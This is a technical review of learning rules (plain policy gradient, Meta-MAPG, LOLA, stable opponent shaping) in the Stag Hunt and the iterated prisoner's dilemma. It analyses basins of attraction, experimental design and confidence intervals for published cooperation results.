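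Cooperating after a good signal costs player 1 one point now and raises the chance of another good signal by b₂(1 − 2ε). With g = γ(1 − 2ε), a good signal is worth (2b₂ − a)/(1 − gab₂) more to player 1 than a bad one. Cooperating therefore pays when

gb₂(2b₂ − a)/(1 − gab₂) > 1

which simplifies to 2gb₂² > 1. This gives the last column of the table. The players always see the same signal, so their learning speeds differ only through 2gb₂² − 1 and 2ga² − 1. The method used for replicator dynamics in the Stag Hunt then gives the separatrix:

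a² + ab₂ + b₂² = 3/(2g)

The starting policies in effect turned the dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Both players already punished every bad signal, so they only had to learn to cooperate often enough after a good one. A more accurate signal lowered this threshold because players were less likely to punish cooperation or overlook a defection.

These results don't measure how often randomly started learners cooperate. If the probability after a good signal could start anywhere between 0 and 1, the calculated shares would fall to 7%, 11% and 15%, even with punishment in place. Zhang, Ren and Li correctly present their figures as a measure of the region around the cooperative equilibrium.

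They also prove that gradient learners reach any strict equilibrium if they start close enough to it. In this game, the theorem guarantees convergence only from starting points less than 0.001 away, but many of the successful runs started more than 0.1 away, so the theorem is a poor substitute for measuring the basin of attraction.

### Exact or sampled gradients

A program can calculate the exact gradient for two memory-one policies from the Markov chain they form. With exact gradients, the starting policies fully determine each outcome, so the results measure the basins of attraction. Calculating them requires knowing the payoffs and the partner's policy, which learners in larger environments don't know. Sampled gradients are closer to that situation, but the results then reflect estimation error as well as the shape of the basins.

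Foerster and colleagues compared exact gradients with sampled ones, using 50 training runs for the exact version. Naive learners ended in mutual defection with both, though sampling made the results noisier.

Sampling makes the probabilities that players rarely use the hardest to learn. If each player cooperates in 5% of rounds, independently of the other, mutual cooperation occurs in one round out of 400. A batch of 32 games with 20 rounds each would contain it fewer than twice on average, which is far too little data to learn how to respond to it.

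Experimenters who use sampled gradients should repeat the test with larger batches. If the cooperation rate changes, the original rate depended partly on the gradient estimator. In these small games, it is easier to start with exact gradients and then add sampling as a separate experiment.

### Step size and optimiser

The same step size can have very different effects depending on whether the learner maximises its total payoff or its average payoff per round. At γ = 0.95, the gradient of the total is 20 times as large as the gradient of the average.

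Suppose two memory-one players start out cooperating with probability 0.5 after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and update these probabilities with a step size of 0.1. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the slope of the total payoff with respect to each probability is about −7. The first update would therefore lower all four probabilities from 0.5 to 0, so both players would defect after every outcome. If they learned from the average payoff instead, the same update would lower each probability by less than 0.04.

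A simple check is to halve the step size and rerun the same starts for twice as many updates, which should hardly change the outcomes. Experimenters also need to check that a new rule isn't doing better merely because it takes larger steps. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested this in the Stag Hunt by rescaling the plain learner's steps to match the average size of the new rule's early updates. The plain learner reached stag in 27.2% of cases, almost the same as before the rescaling.

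Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, so rarely used probabilities move faster relative to the others. If every step on a logit had the same size, learners in the Stag Hunt with a threshold of 2/3 would reach stag from about 28% of uniform starts, compared with 30% under plain gradient steps. The effect is probably larger in the iterated dilemma, where some gradients can be hundreds of times smaller than others. Plain steps are therefore a cleaner baseline than Adam, unless every rule in the comparison uses Adam.

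### Entropy bonuses and forced exploration

Many policy gradient programs add an entropy bonus, a reward for acting unpredictably, to stop a learner from settling on one action too early. The bonus is largest when both actions are equally likely. If the learner takes one action with probability x, a bonus with weight β adds β ln((1 − x)/x) to the slope with respect to x.

In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2, this makes stag harder to reach. If both players start with the same probability of choosing stag, they end near stag only when that probability is above 0.67 without a bonus, 0.69 at β = 0.1 and 0.81 at β = 0.3. When β is above about 0.32, stag is no longer a resting point, and the learners end near hare from every start.

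Shcherbinin and colleagues used a bonus weight of 0.01 for their neural networks, as did Lerer and Peysakhovich for a version of the video game Pong. On the payoff scale used here, 0.01 would have almost no effect. But some programs rescale payoffs before calculating the gradient, so we can't judge the bonus's strength from its weight alone.

In the iterated dilemma, the bonus helps players gather data about outcomes they would otherwise rarely see, but it pulls p and q towards one half, which reduces reciprocity. Forced exploration also reduces reciprocity, by a fifth if players choose at random in 20% of rounds. The share of uniformly drawn reactive policies with reciprocity above 1/2 then drops from 12.5% to 7%. Zhang, Ren and Li describe a trade-off for their sampled learner, in which more exploration reduces the number of samples needed but leaves the final policies further from equilibrium.

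Exploration had a large effect on a different kind of learner in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), where a Q-learner trained against itself at γ = 0.6. No runs cooperated when it explored with probability 0.2, and cooperation became more common with less exploration and smaller steps. An experimenter who needs a bonus or forced exploration during training should reduce it to zero before measuring cooperation.

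### A minimal specification

The settings below are enough to reproduce a baseline on both games. They use exact gradients, so only the starting policies are random.

| Choice | Stag Hunt | Iterated dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs R, S, T, P | 5, 0, 4, 2 | 3, 0, 5, 1 |
| Length | One round | γ = 0.95, with no last round |
| Policy | One logit | Five logits: the opening move and the four outcomes |
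| Starting policies | Each probability uniform between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player | The same |
| Quantity to maximise | Expected payoff | Expected discounted total × (1 − γ) |
| Update | Exact gradient, both players at once, step size 0.1 | The same |
| Optimiser and bonus | Plain steps, no entropy bonus | The same |
| Number of starts | 1,000, reused for every learning rule | The same |

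The program draws a starting probability u uniformly and sets the logit to ln(u/(1 − u)). Runs should be long enough that doubling the number of updates doesn't change the outcomes. The experimenter should save both players' starting and final policies so that others can apply a different definition of success.

Checking the program against a few known results will catch most programming errors. In the iterated dilemma, two tit-for-tat players should each have an expected discounted total of 60, and two players who always defect should each get 20. A player who always defects against win-stay lose-shift should get about 61. If the program forces all five probabilities in each policy to be equal, every run should end in defection. In the Stag Hunt, about 30% of starts should lead to stag.

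## A side-by-side test of four learning rules on both games

Shcherbinin and colleagues ran four learning rules on both games: plain policy gradient and three versions of Meta-MAPG, which takes account of future learning. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, designed Meta-MAPG for agents whose partners keep changing. Shcherbinin and colleagues instead tested whether it leads more starting policies to cooperation.

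### The ordinary gradient and its two corrections

Plain policy gradient raises a learner's payoff against the partner's present policy. Meta-MAPG also simulates one or more future updates by both players and works out how a small change in the learner's parameters now would affect its payoff after those updates. The change can act through the learner's own later updates (the own-learning term) or through the partner's (the peer-learning term). In Shcherbinin and colleagues' version, the direction of each step is

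ordinary gradient + λ × (own-learning term + peer-learning term)

where λ is the correction strength. The "own-only" and "peer-only" rules each keep one of the two terms, and the full rule keeps both.

Suppose two players in a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2 take gradient steps on their probabilities of cooperating, x and y, and player 1 anticipates one update by player 2 with step size α. That update changes y by α(3x − 2), so a small increase in x raises player 2's next y by 3α times as much. Player 1's expected payoff rises by 3x + 2 per unit of y. The peer-learning term is therefore about 3α(3x + 2), which is positive for every pair of policies.

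Writing k for 3αλ, the two probabilities now follow

dx/dt = 3y − 2 + k(3x + 2)

dy/dt = 3x − 2 + k(3y + 2)

Adding and subtracting these equations, as for plain policy gradient, gives the separatrix x + y = (4/3)(1 − k)/(1 + k).

| k | x + y on the separatrix | Share of uniform starts reaching stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 22% |
| 0.05 | 1.21 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 60% |

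Even a weak correction has a large effect. Starting from (0.9, 0.4), the learners reach hare with plain steps on the probabilities but stag with k = 0.05.

The own-learning term is zero here because player 1's slope, 3y − 2, does not depend on x. If the players use logits instead, the term multiplies each player's own gradient by 1 + αλx(1 − x)(1 − 2x)(3y − 2). At α = 0.1 and λ = 1, this factor is always within 2% of 1, so it slightly changes how fast a player moves without changing the direction.

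In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the peer-learning term is −α(4 − x), which pushes towards defection because a more cooperative player gives the partner a larger gain from defecting. When players remember earlier moves, however, a partner gains from cooperating only with a player who reciprocates strongly enough, so a player can make the partner's next update more cooperative by reciprocating more.

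Plain policy gradient does not use the partner's parameters, but Kim and colleagues' main algorithm uses them during training to compute the peer-learning term. When the learner had to estimate those parameters from the partner's actions, it performed worse, though still better than a version without the peer-learning term.

### Measuring entry into the cooperative basin

*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) proves that policy gradient converges to a stable equilibrium if it starts close enough to it. When a game has several stable equilibria, this result does not determine which one the learners reach from an arbitrary start. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore define a *basin-entry probability* for a chosen target, such as the payoff-dominant equilibrium. It is the chance that, after a fixed number of updates, the policies lie in a region around the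 target from which plain policy gradient is guaranteed to converge to it.

They prove that the peer-learning term enlarges this guaranteed region if the term points towards the target at nearby points. But the guaranteed region is only part of the true basin, which may not grow with it. Also, when policies are parameterised by logits, mutual stag corresponds to infinite parameters, so no such region can surround it. The evidence for the peer-learning term therefore comes from the experiments, which counted a run as successful if its final cooperation passed a cut-off.

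In the Stag Hunt, Shcherbinin and colleagues tried five cut-offs from 0.78 to 0.86, and the rules with the peer-learning term did better at all of them. A much stricter cut-off could have counted slow runs as failures. With payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2 and a step size of 0.1, two plain logit learners that both start at 0.7 take about 190 updates to pass 0.86 and about 1,300 to pass 0.99. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) describes the same effect in physical systems, where the share of starting points that have reached an outcome approaches the full basin share only after enough time.

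The cut-off probably matters more in the iterated dilemma, where pairs can stay for a long time at partial cooperation or settle into a pattern where one player exploits the other. Shcherbinin and colleagues varied the cut-off only in the Stag Hunt.

An experimenter can estimate a basin's share from a regular grid of starting policies or from random ones. A grid suits the Stag Hunt because the game has only two probabilities, and the grid also shows where the separatrix runs. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two memory-one players have ten probabilities between them, so a grid with 21 values for each would need more than 16 trillion runs.

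Random starts avoid this problem. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) point out in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* that the standard error of a share p estimated from n random starts is √(p(1 − p)/n), however many dimensions the system has. They also tested a pendulum with basins so finely interleaved that rounding errors changed the outcome of individual runs, but the estimated shares hardly changed. This is encouraging for the iterated dilemma, whose basins can also have complicated boundaries.

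The smaller a basin's share of starts, the more runs we need to estimate that share to within a given percentage of its value. A share of 8% needs about 4.3 times as many runs as a share of 27%.

### The four rules compared

Shcherbinin and colleagues ran each rule with the same 100 random seeds on each game. Plain policy gradient and the own-only rule had identical results, so they share a row.

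| Rule | Stag Hunt runs reaching cooperation | Dilemma runs reaching cooperation | 95% interval, Stag Hunt | 95% interval, dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient and own-only | 27% | 8% | 19.3 to 36.4 | 4.1 to 15.0 |
| Peer-only | 42% | 32% | 32.8 to 51.8 | 23.7 to 41.7 |
| Full rule | 42% | 37% | 32.8 to 51.8 | 28.2 to 46.8 |

The peer-learning term produced the whole gain in the Stag Hunt and most or all of it in the iterated dilemma. Shcherbinin and colleagues say the own-learning term had no effect because it vanishes at an equilibrium. For the Stag Hunt, the 2% bound is a better explanation, because the basin learners end up in is determined far from any equilibrium.

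In the iterated dilemma, the full rule succeeded in five more runs than the peer-only rule. This difference is too small to show that own-learning helps, but it does not rule out a modest benefit. Kim and colleagues found that removing either the own-learning term or the peer-learning term clearly lowered the learner's reward in their own iterated dilemma.

The two experiments measured different things. Kim and colleagues trained one player's starting policy to earn as much as possible while it and a plain policy gradient partner went through a series of updates. The own-learning term could matter more in their experiment because the player had to prepare for its own later changes. The trained player learned to cooperate at first and then exploit its partner's cooperation, so a high reward for a Meta-MAPG player is not evidence of mutual cooperation.

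### Confidence intervals and paired seeds

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. The usual textbook interval for a success rate p̂ in n runs is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that this interval has zero width when every run fails or every run succeeds. After ten failures in ten runs, it would imply that success is impossible.

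The Wilson interval contains every true rate p for which the observed rate is within z standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) derives the result by solving a quadratic equation:

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

For 8 successes in 100 runs, the Wilson interval has a centre of 9.6% and a half-width of 5.4 points, and runs from 4.1% to 15.0%. The textbook interval would run from 2.7% to 13.3%. For ten failures in ten runs, the Wilson interval for the success rate extends up to 28%.

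The Stag Hunt intervals for the plain and peer-only rules overlap between 32.8% and 36.4%. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists as a common error the belief that overlapping intervals mean there is no significant difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends calculating an interval for the difference itself. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the difference is 15 points, with an interval from 2 to 28.

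The runs were not independent, though, because the rules shared seeds. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that sharing seeds changes the variance of the difference to

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)/n

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two rules' outcomes and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes on the same seed. Pairing narrows the interval when ρ is positive. Sharma found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in a simulated economy and suggests that a given seed usually led both versions of the simulation into the same basin.

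In the Stag Hunt, the outcomes of the peer-only rule and plain policy gradient are very likely to be positively correlated. Each player's gain from cooperating rises with the other's cooperation, so with exact gradients and small steps, an extra push towards stag cannot turn a success into a failure. If those conditions held, the peer-only rule succeeded in all 27 runs where plain policy gradient did, plus 15 others. The correlation would then be 0.71, and the interval for the difference in success rates would narrow to 8 to 22 points.

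Shcherbinin and colleagues do not report how many seeds changed outcome in each direction. McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no results needs these counts because, as *TRIAGE* explains, it uses only the pairs in which one method succeeded and the other failed. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the mid-p version of the test performed well. If 15 seeds changed in favour of the peer-only rule and none changed against it, this version gives a p-value of about 0.00003. If the two methods succeeded on entirely different seeds, with 42 changes in favour and 27 against, the p-value is about 0.07.

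The result for the iterated prisoner's dilemma depends less on the pairing. Even if the plain and peer-only rules never succeeded on the same seed, 32 successes against 8 would give a p-value below 0.001.

A shared seed may guarantee only the same starting policies, because rules that sample different numbers of games soon use different random numbers. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests separate seeds for the agent and the environment. In these games, one seed could set the starting policies and another could control the randomness in play.

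### Does the peer-learning term help more in the dilemma?

Shcherbinin and colleagues describe the effect as a roughly four- to fivefold increase in the iterated dilemma and an increase of about 1.6 times in the Stag Hunt. Part of this contrast comes from plain policy gradient's low success rate in the dilemma. Wolfe and Plotkin show that few random partners in that game reciprocate strongly enough for cooperation to bring a higher reward than defection. A rule that succeeded in every run would score 12.5 times plain policy gradient's rate in the dilemma and 3.7 times its rate in the Stag Hunt.

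*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives a medical example of the same problem. Lowering a risk from 80% to 64% and lowering one from 5% to 4% both cut the risk by a fifth, but the first prevents sixteen times as many cases. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical trials, recommends reporting both absolute and relative effects because ratios alone can exaggerate an effect on a rare outcome.

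The next table compares each rule with plain policy gradient. The intervals are calculated as if the runs were independent. The last column is the gain divided by the percentage of runs that failed under plain policy gradient.

| Comparison | Gain in percentage points | Ratio | Gain as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, peer-only or full rule | 15 [2, 28] | 1.6 | 21% |
| Dilemma, peer-only | 24 [13, 35] | 4.0 | 26% |
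| Dilemma, full rule | 29 [18, 40] | 4.6 | 32% |

The gain is still larger in the dilemma, but the games look much more alike by this measure. The gains differ by 9 points for the peer-only rule (interval −8 to 26) and by 14 points for the full rule (interval −3 to 31). Both intervals include zero, so they do not establish that the peer-learning term adds more successes in the dilemma than in Stag Hunt.

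The ratio is also imprecise because it divides by only eight successes. If plain policy gradient had succeeded three more times, the peer-only ratio would have fallen from 4.0 to 2.9, but the absolute gain would have fallen only from 24 points to 21. The 95% interval for the ratio of 4.0 runs from about 1.9 to 8.2.

### The Stag Hunt grid and its controls

On a 21 by 21 grid of starting policies, the cooperative share in the Stag Hunt rose from 27.0% under plain policy gradient to 42.6% under the full rule. Shcherbinin and colleagues ran several seeds from each point and counted a point as gained if the full rule succeeded on at least half of its seeds and plain policy gradient succeeded on fewer than half. They found 72 gained points, concentrated along the separatrix, and no lost ones.

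They also measured whether the correction pointed towards mutual cooperation. The cosine of the angle between the correction and the direction of mutual cooperation averaged 0.83 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) and was never negative. They take the absence of negative cosines and lost points as support for their account of the peer-learning term.

Both results follow from the payoffs if the gradients are exact and T is at least P. A partner's cooperation then never lowers a player's payoff, so the peer-learning term never pushes either player away from stag. With logit parameters and payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2, the calculated mean cosine over the whole square is about 0.84, very close to the measured value. A harder test would use a Stag Hunt in which T is below P, such as one with payoffs of 4, 0, 1 and 3. In that game, a player who cooperates less than a third of the time is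 better off if the partner hunts hare, so the peer-learning term can push towards hare.

Increasing the correction strength from 0 to 5 raised the cooperative share steadily from 29.8% to 62.8%, as we would expect if the correction term moves the separatrix. The 42% in the main comparison is therefore the result for only one correction strength. In the control with matched step sizes described earlier, the full rule reached stag in 43.3% of cases, against 27.2% for plain policy gradient, so larger steps do not explain the gain.

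### Checking the baseline against the calculation

Shcherbinin and colleagues say that rewards lie between −1 and 1 but do not state the payoffs of either game. They also do not state the number of rounds in the dilemma, the distribution of starting policies for the 100 seeds, or the correction strength in the main comparison, so nobody can reproduce the main table from the published description alone.

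The Stag Hunt baseline is at least plausible because the sweep's 29.8% at zero correction strength matches the share calculated earlier for logit learners with a threshold of 2/3. The lower 27.0% figure could come from the edges of the grid. At the same threshold, a 21 by 21 grid from 0.02 to 0.98 has 133 of 441 points (30.2%) in the stag basin. A grid from 0.05 to 0.95 omits some of the extreme starts from which logit learners often reach stag, and the share falls to 27.4%.

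This agreement is not enough to identify the payoffs, because a slightly different threshold with another grid could give the same result. The 100-seed comparison is an even weaker check, because its interval, from 19.3% to 36.4%, also contains 22.2%, the calculated share for learners that take gradient steps directly on their probabilities.

We cannot check the dilemma baseline in this way, because it depends on the unstated payoffs and starting distribution. The description of the policies as "finite-horizon" also leaves open whether players could tell which round was last. If they could, the game had no cooperative equilibrium for the basin-entry probability to refer to. Comparing the rules within the dilemma is still useful because they shared the same set-up, but the 8% is not a general estimate of how often policy gradient cooperates.

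### Switching the correction off

A permanent correction can make learning stop at a point that is not an equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose using the correction to reach the cooperative basin, then reducing the correction to zero. They tested this in the Stag Hunt with 80 paired seeds and 2,000 updates.

| Schedule | Runs reaching stag | 95% interval |
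|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 31.25% | 22.2 to 42.1 |
| Full rule throughout | 41.25% | 31.1 to 52.2 |
| Full rule, then plain policy gradient | 42.50% | 32.3 to 53.4 |

The two schedules with a correction succeeded in 33 and 34 runs, and cooperation was almost perfectly steady in the second half of training under both. Switching the correction off therefore did no harm, but there was also little instability to fix. With payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2, the peer-learning term pushes learners towards stag everywhere, so leaving it on does not move them away from mutual stag.

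The iterated dilemma would be a more demanding test because generous tit-for-tat can collapse after a tiny disturbance, whereas mutual stag is stable under plain policy gradient. Some pairs might return to defection once a correction that rewards reciprocity is removed. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested only a permanent correction in the dilemma, so they did not measure how many of the 32% or 37% would have kept cooperating under the ordinary rule.

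### Neural networks

Shcherbinin and colleagues also tested the corrections on neural networks trained with PPO, with each agent learning separately. They ran 25 paired seeds per rule. They approximated the correction terms and limited their combined size to that of the ordinary gradient. A fifth version, "handoff", switched the corrections off partway through training.

The four rules differed notably in only one environment, a layout of the cooking game Overcooked in which two cooks must pass items across the counter that separates them. The median score was zero for every rule.

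| Rule | Mean score | Best run | Mean of the other 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3.10 | 34.5 | 1.8 |
| Own-only | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.0 |
| Peer-only | 4.77 | 117 | 0.1 |
| Full rule | 2.71 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Handoff | 0.21 | 2.25 | 0.1 |

One run produced almost all of the peer-only rule's score. Plain PPO learned the task more often, with four runs scoring at least 3. No handoff run reached that score. Shcherbinin and colleagues do not claim an advantage for Meta-MAPG here and call the result fragile.

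The rules performed about equally in three navigation and communication tasks. Every run succeeded on the first task, between 16 and 18 of 25 succeeded on the second, and every run failed on the third.

In the neural version of the iterated dilemma, every run of every rule ended in mutual defection. If the peer-only rule had kept its 32% success rate from the smaller experiment, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in ten thousand. But Shcherbinin and colleagues had to use a substitute environment, which they describe as a short dilemma without memory, so it had no cooperative equilibrium to learn.

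The scoring could also have missed partial cooperation. During evaluation, each agent always took its most probable action, so an agent that had learned to cooperate 49% of the time would have defected in every round.

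## Comparing rules that anticipate the partner's learning

Two players in the iterated dilemma can learn to cooperate if each accounts for how its policy will change the other's next update. Researchers call this opponent shaping, and Meta-MAPG's peer-learning term is one form of it. Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known shaping rule, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). Pairs of LOLA learners usually cooperate in the iterated dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, they learned to hunt stag in one published experiment and hare in another.

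### Differentiating through the partner's next step

A plain policy gradient learner raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂) while treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner raises the return it would get after the partner had taken one plain gradient step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here η is the step size that the learner assumes for its partner. If the step is small, this return is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

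The second part multiplies the partner's coming movement by what that movement is worth to the learner. Both factors depend on θ₁, so differentiating gives three terms:

∇₁V₁ + (∇₁Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁ + (∇₁∇₂V₁)ᵀΔθ₂

The first term is the ordinary gradient. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, calls the second "shape" and the third "anticipate". With the shaping term, the learner changes its policy so that the partner's next step will be more useful to the learner. The anticipation term takes the partner's step as given and adapts the learner's policy to the one the partner is about to have.

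Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term, but several later papers keep it, so "LOLA" can refer to two slightly different rules. Both need the partner's payoffs and parameters.

### How the shaping term rewards reciprocity

In the iterated donation game with reactive policies, a plain learner becomes more cooperative if its partner's degree of reciprocity is above c/b. Player 1 can therefore teach player 2 to cooperate by reciprocating strongly enough. Player 1 always benefits when player 2 cooperates more, which gives it an incentive to reciprocate more, but its gradient reflects this incentive only if it differentiates through player 2's update.

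Suppose both players start by flipping coins, with b = 2 and c = 1. The three terms then have these slopes:

| Term | Slope for p₁ | Slope for q₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shaping | +2η | −2η |
| Anticipation | +0.5η | −0.5η |

Each player has one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates and another of cooperating after its partner defects. The ordinary gradient lowers both equally, so the players defect more and still don't reciprocate. The shaping term raises the first probability and lowers the second.

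With η = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the original rule takes both players from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.65, 0.25) and then to (0.87, 0.02). After these two updates they cooperate in about 13% of rounds, down from 50%. But their reciprocity is now 0.85, well above the required 1/2, so plain policy gradient would lead them from here to full cooperation, whereas it leads to mutual defection from the original coin flips.

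If neither player ever cooperates, p₁ is never used and its ordinary gradient is zero. The shaping term still has a slope of b²η in p₁, or 4η here, because a player who would return cooperation gives its partner less reason to keep defecting. This helps learners that use logits much less, because a partner close to always defecting hardly changes its probabilities at each step.

### The original experiments

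Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2, each 2 lower than in this donation game. Each policy had five probabilities, and the discount factor was 0.96. They trained 50 pairs with each rule.

| Rule used by both players | Agreement with tit-for-tat | Mean payoff per round (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) |
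| Plain gradient, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) |

Mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2, so the plain learners almost always defected and the LOLA learners mostly cooperated. The plain learners' 20% agreement with tit-for-tat is probably the share of the five states, including the start, in which both players respond as tit-for-tat would. The paper describes these learners as defecting in every state, and two players who always defect match tit-for-tat only in the state after mutual defection. If so, the 81% figure is also a share of states, not the share of pairs that learned tit-for-tat.

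The next table gives a player's average payoff for each combination of exact learners.

| Player's rule | Partner uses plain gradient | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A player does better with LOLA whichever rule the partner uses. Foerster and colleagues tried a second-order version, which assumes that the partner is a LOLA learner. Against ordinary LOLA it earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA earned against itself, so they found no incentive for an arms race.

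LOLA then played a round-robin tournament against several older algorithms, including Q-learners and WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), which varies its learning rate depending on whether it is winning. Each match lasted 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average return in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. It finished near the middle in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

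### Two opposite results in the Stag Hunt

A learner cannot reciprocate in a one-shot Stag Hunt, so LOLA works there by moving the separatrix. It does this through its shaping term, which is the previous section's peer-learning term with one anticipated update. The 2019 paper *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* makes the general point that LOLA's extra term changes the region of attraction of stable outcomes.

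The anticipation term on its own does not move the separatrix. With payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2 and gradient steps on x and y, the two players' probabilities of playing stag, the term adds k(3x − 2) to player 1's slope, where k = 3η. This is zero at the saddle, and the separatrix stays at x + y = 4/3. Adding the shaping term moves the separatrix to x + y = (4/3)/(1 + 2k). At k = 0.1, LOLA with both terms reaches stag from about 40% of uniformly random starting points, almost the same as the 41% with shaping alone.

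Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, tested the version with both terms. They simulated 200,000 learners, paired at random for each update, in a Stag Hunt where hunting hare always yields 1 and hunting stag yields s if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. The learners started out choosing stag or hare with nearly equal probability. A population of plain learners ended up hunting hare, while a population of LOLA learners ended up hunting stag.

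The cooperation threshold in this game is 1/s, so plain learners at a coin flip move towards stag only if s is above 2. We can also calculate where LOLA changes the outcome. For two learners at a coin flip, with the paper's separate logit for each action and its step size of 1, the direction of learning has the sign of

s/2 − 1 + s(s − 1)/8

This is positive when s is above about 1.70. LOLA therefore turns these learners from hare to stag when s is between about 1.70 and 2, but does not change their direction outside that range. Bouteiller and colleagues say that the learning rate affects only the speed of their dynamics, but in LOLA it also multiplies the correction. If both the actual and assumed rates were 0.1, the range would shrink to between about 1.95 and 2.

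*Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result for a much riskier Stag Hunt. Its payoffs were R = 4, S = −10, T = 3 and P = 1, which give a cooperation threshold of 11/12. Over 100 runs, two LOLA learners averaged 0.90 each, about what two players would get if each hunted stag 1% of the time.

In the same paper's experiments, LOLA failed the Stag Hunt but earned the full payoff for mutual cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

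The failure probably occurred because LOLA's correction was too small. When both players are equally likely to choose stag or hare, stag's expected payoff is 5 points below hare's. If the learners used one logit each and the paper's example step size of 0.1, the correction would offset only about 0.2 of those points. With Bouteiller and colleagues' larger step size and two logits per player, it would offset 4.5, still not quite enough. The two results are consistent because both the payoffs and the strength of the correction differed.

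### Displaced fixed points and stable opponent shaping

LOLA can also move learners away from an outcome where neither wants to change. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, demonstrate this with a game about two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem. The riders choose efforts x and y, and their payoffs are

V₁ = 2x − (x + y)²

V₂ = 2y − (x + y)²

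Plain learners settle where x + y = 1, with an average payoff of 0. LOLA learners with step size α can settle only where x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α). At α = 0.1, this sum is 4/3 and their average payoff is −4/9. Each rider pushes harder because it expects the other to give way, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour.

Removing the shaping term solves this problem. The remaining rule, LookAhead, keeps the ordinary gradient and the anticipation term, and preserves the game's fixed points. But LookAhead learners mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

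In stable opponent shaping (SOS), Letcher and colleagues give the shaping term a variable weight between 0 and 1. SOS chooses the weight at each update so that the combined step points less than 90 degrees away from the LookAhead step and the weight shrinks towards zero as the ordinary gradients do. They prove that with small enough steps, SOS converges to stable fixed points from nearby starts and can settle only at fixed points. Across 300 runs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, its losses were almost identical to LOLA's.

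In the Stag Hunt, however, LOLA enlarges the stag basin by displacing a fixed point, the saddle. Moving the saddle towards hare lets more starting policies reach stag. SOS gives up part of this advantage. If two identical learners both start below the cooperation threshold, LookAhead lowers both probabilities of hunting stag. SOS has to do the same, because a step that raised both would point in the opposite direction to LookAhead's, which SOS does not allow. Such a pair ends at hare however strong the shaping term is.

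The same condition doesn't restrict SOS at the coin-flip start in the donation game. There the ordinary gradient lowers p and q together, while the shaping term raises one and lowers the other, so the two directions are at right angles. The anticipation term turns LookAhead slightly toward the shaping direction, so SOS applies shaping at full weight. Reciprocity gives SOS a direction in which it can influence the partner without reversing the LookAhead step, which two identical players in a one-shot Stag Hunt don't have.

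Qiao and colleagues also ran SOS on both games, and its results matched LOLA's, with full cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and 0.90 each in the Stag Hunt.

### Sensitivity to how the policy is stored

LOLA's success in the dilemma depends on how its policies are parameterized. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) kept the five-probability policies but changed how the parameters determine the logits. Raising the parameter for the state where the player had cooperated and the partner had defected now also lowered the logits for the other four states by twice as much. The learners could still represent all the same policies, including tit-for-tat, but LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat in any of 20 runs.

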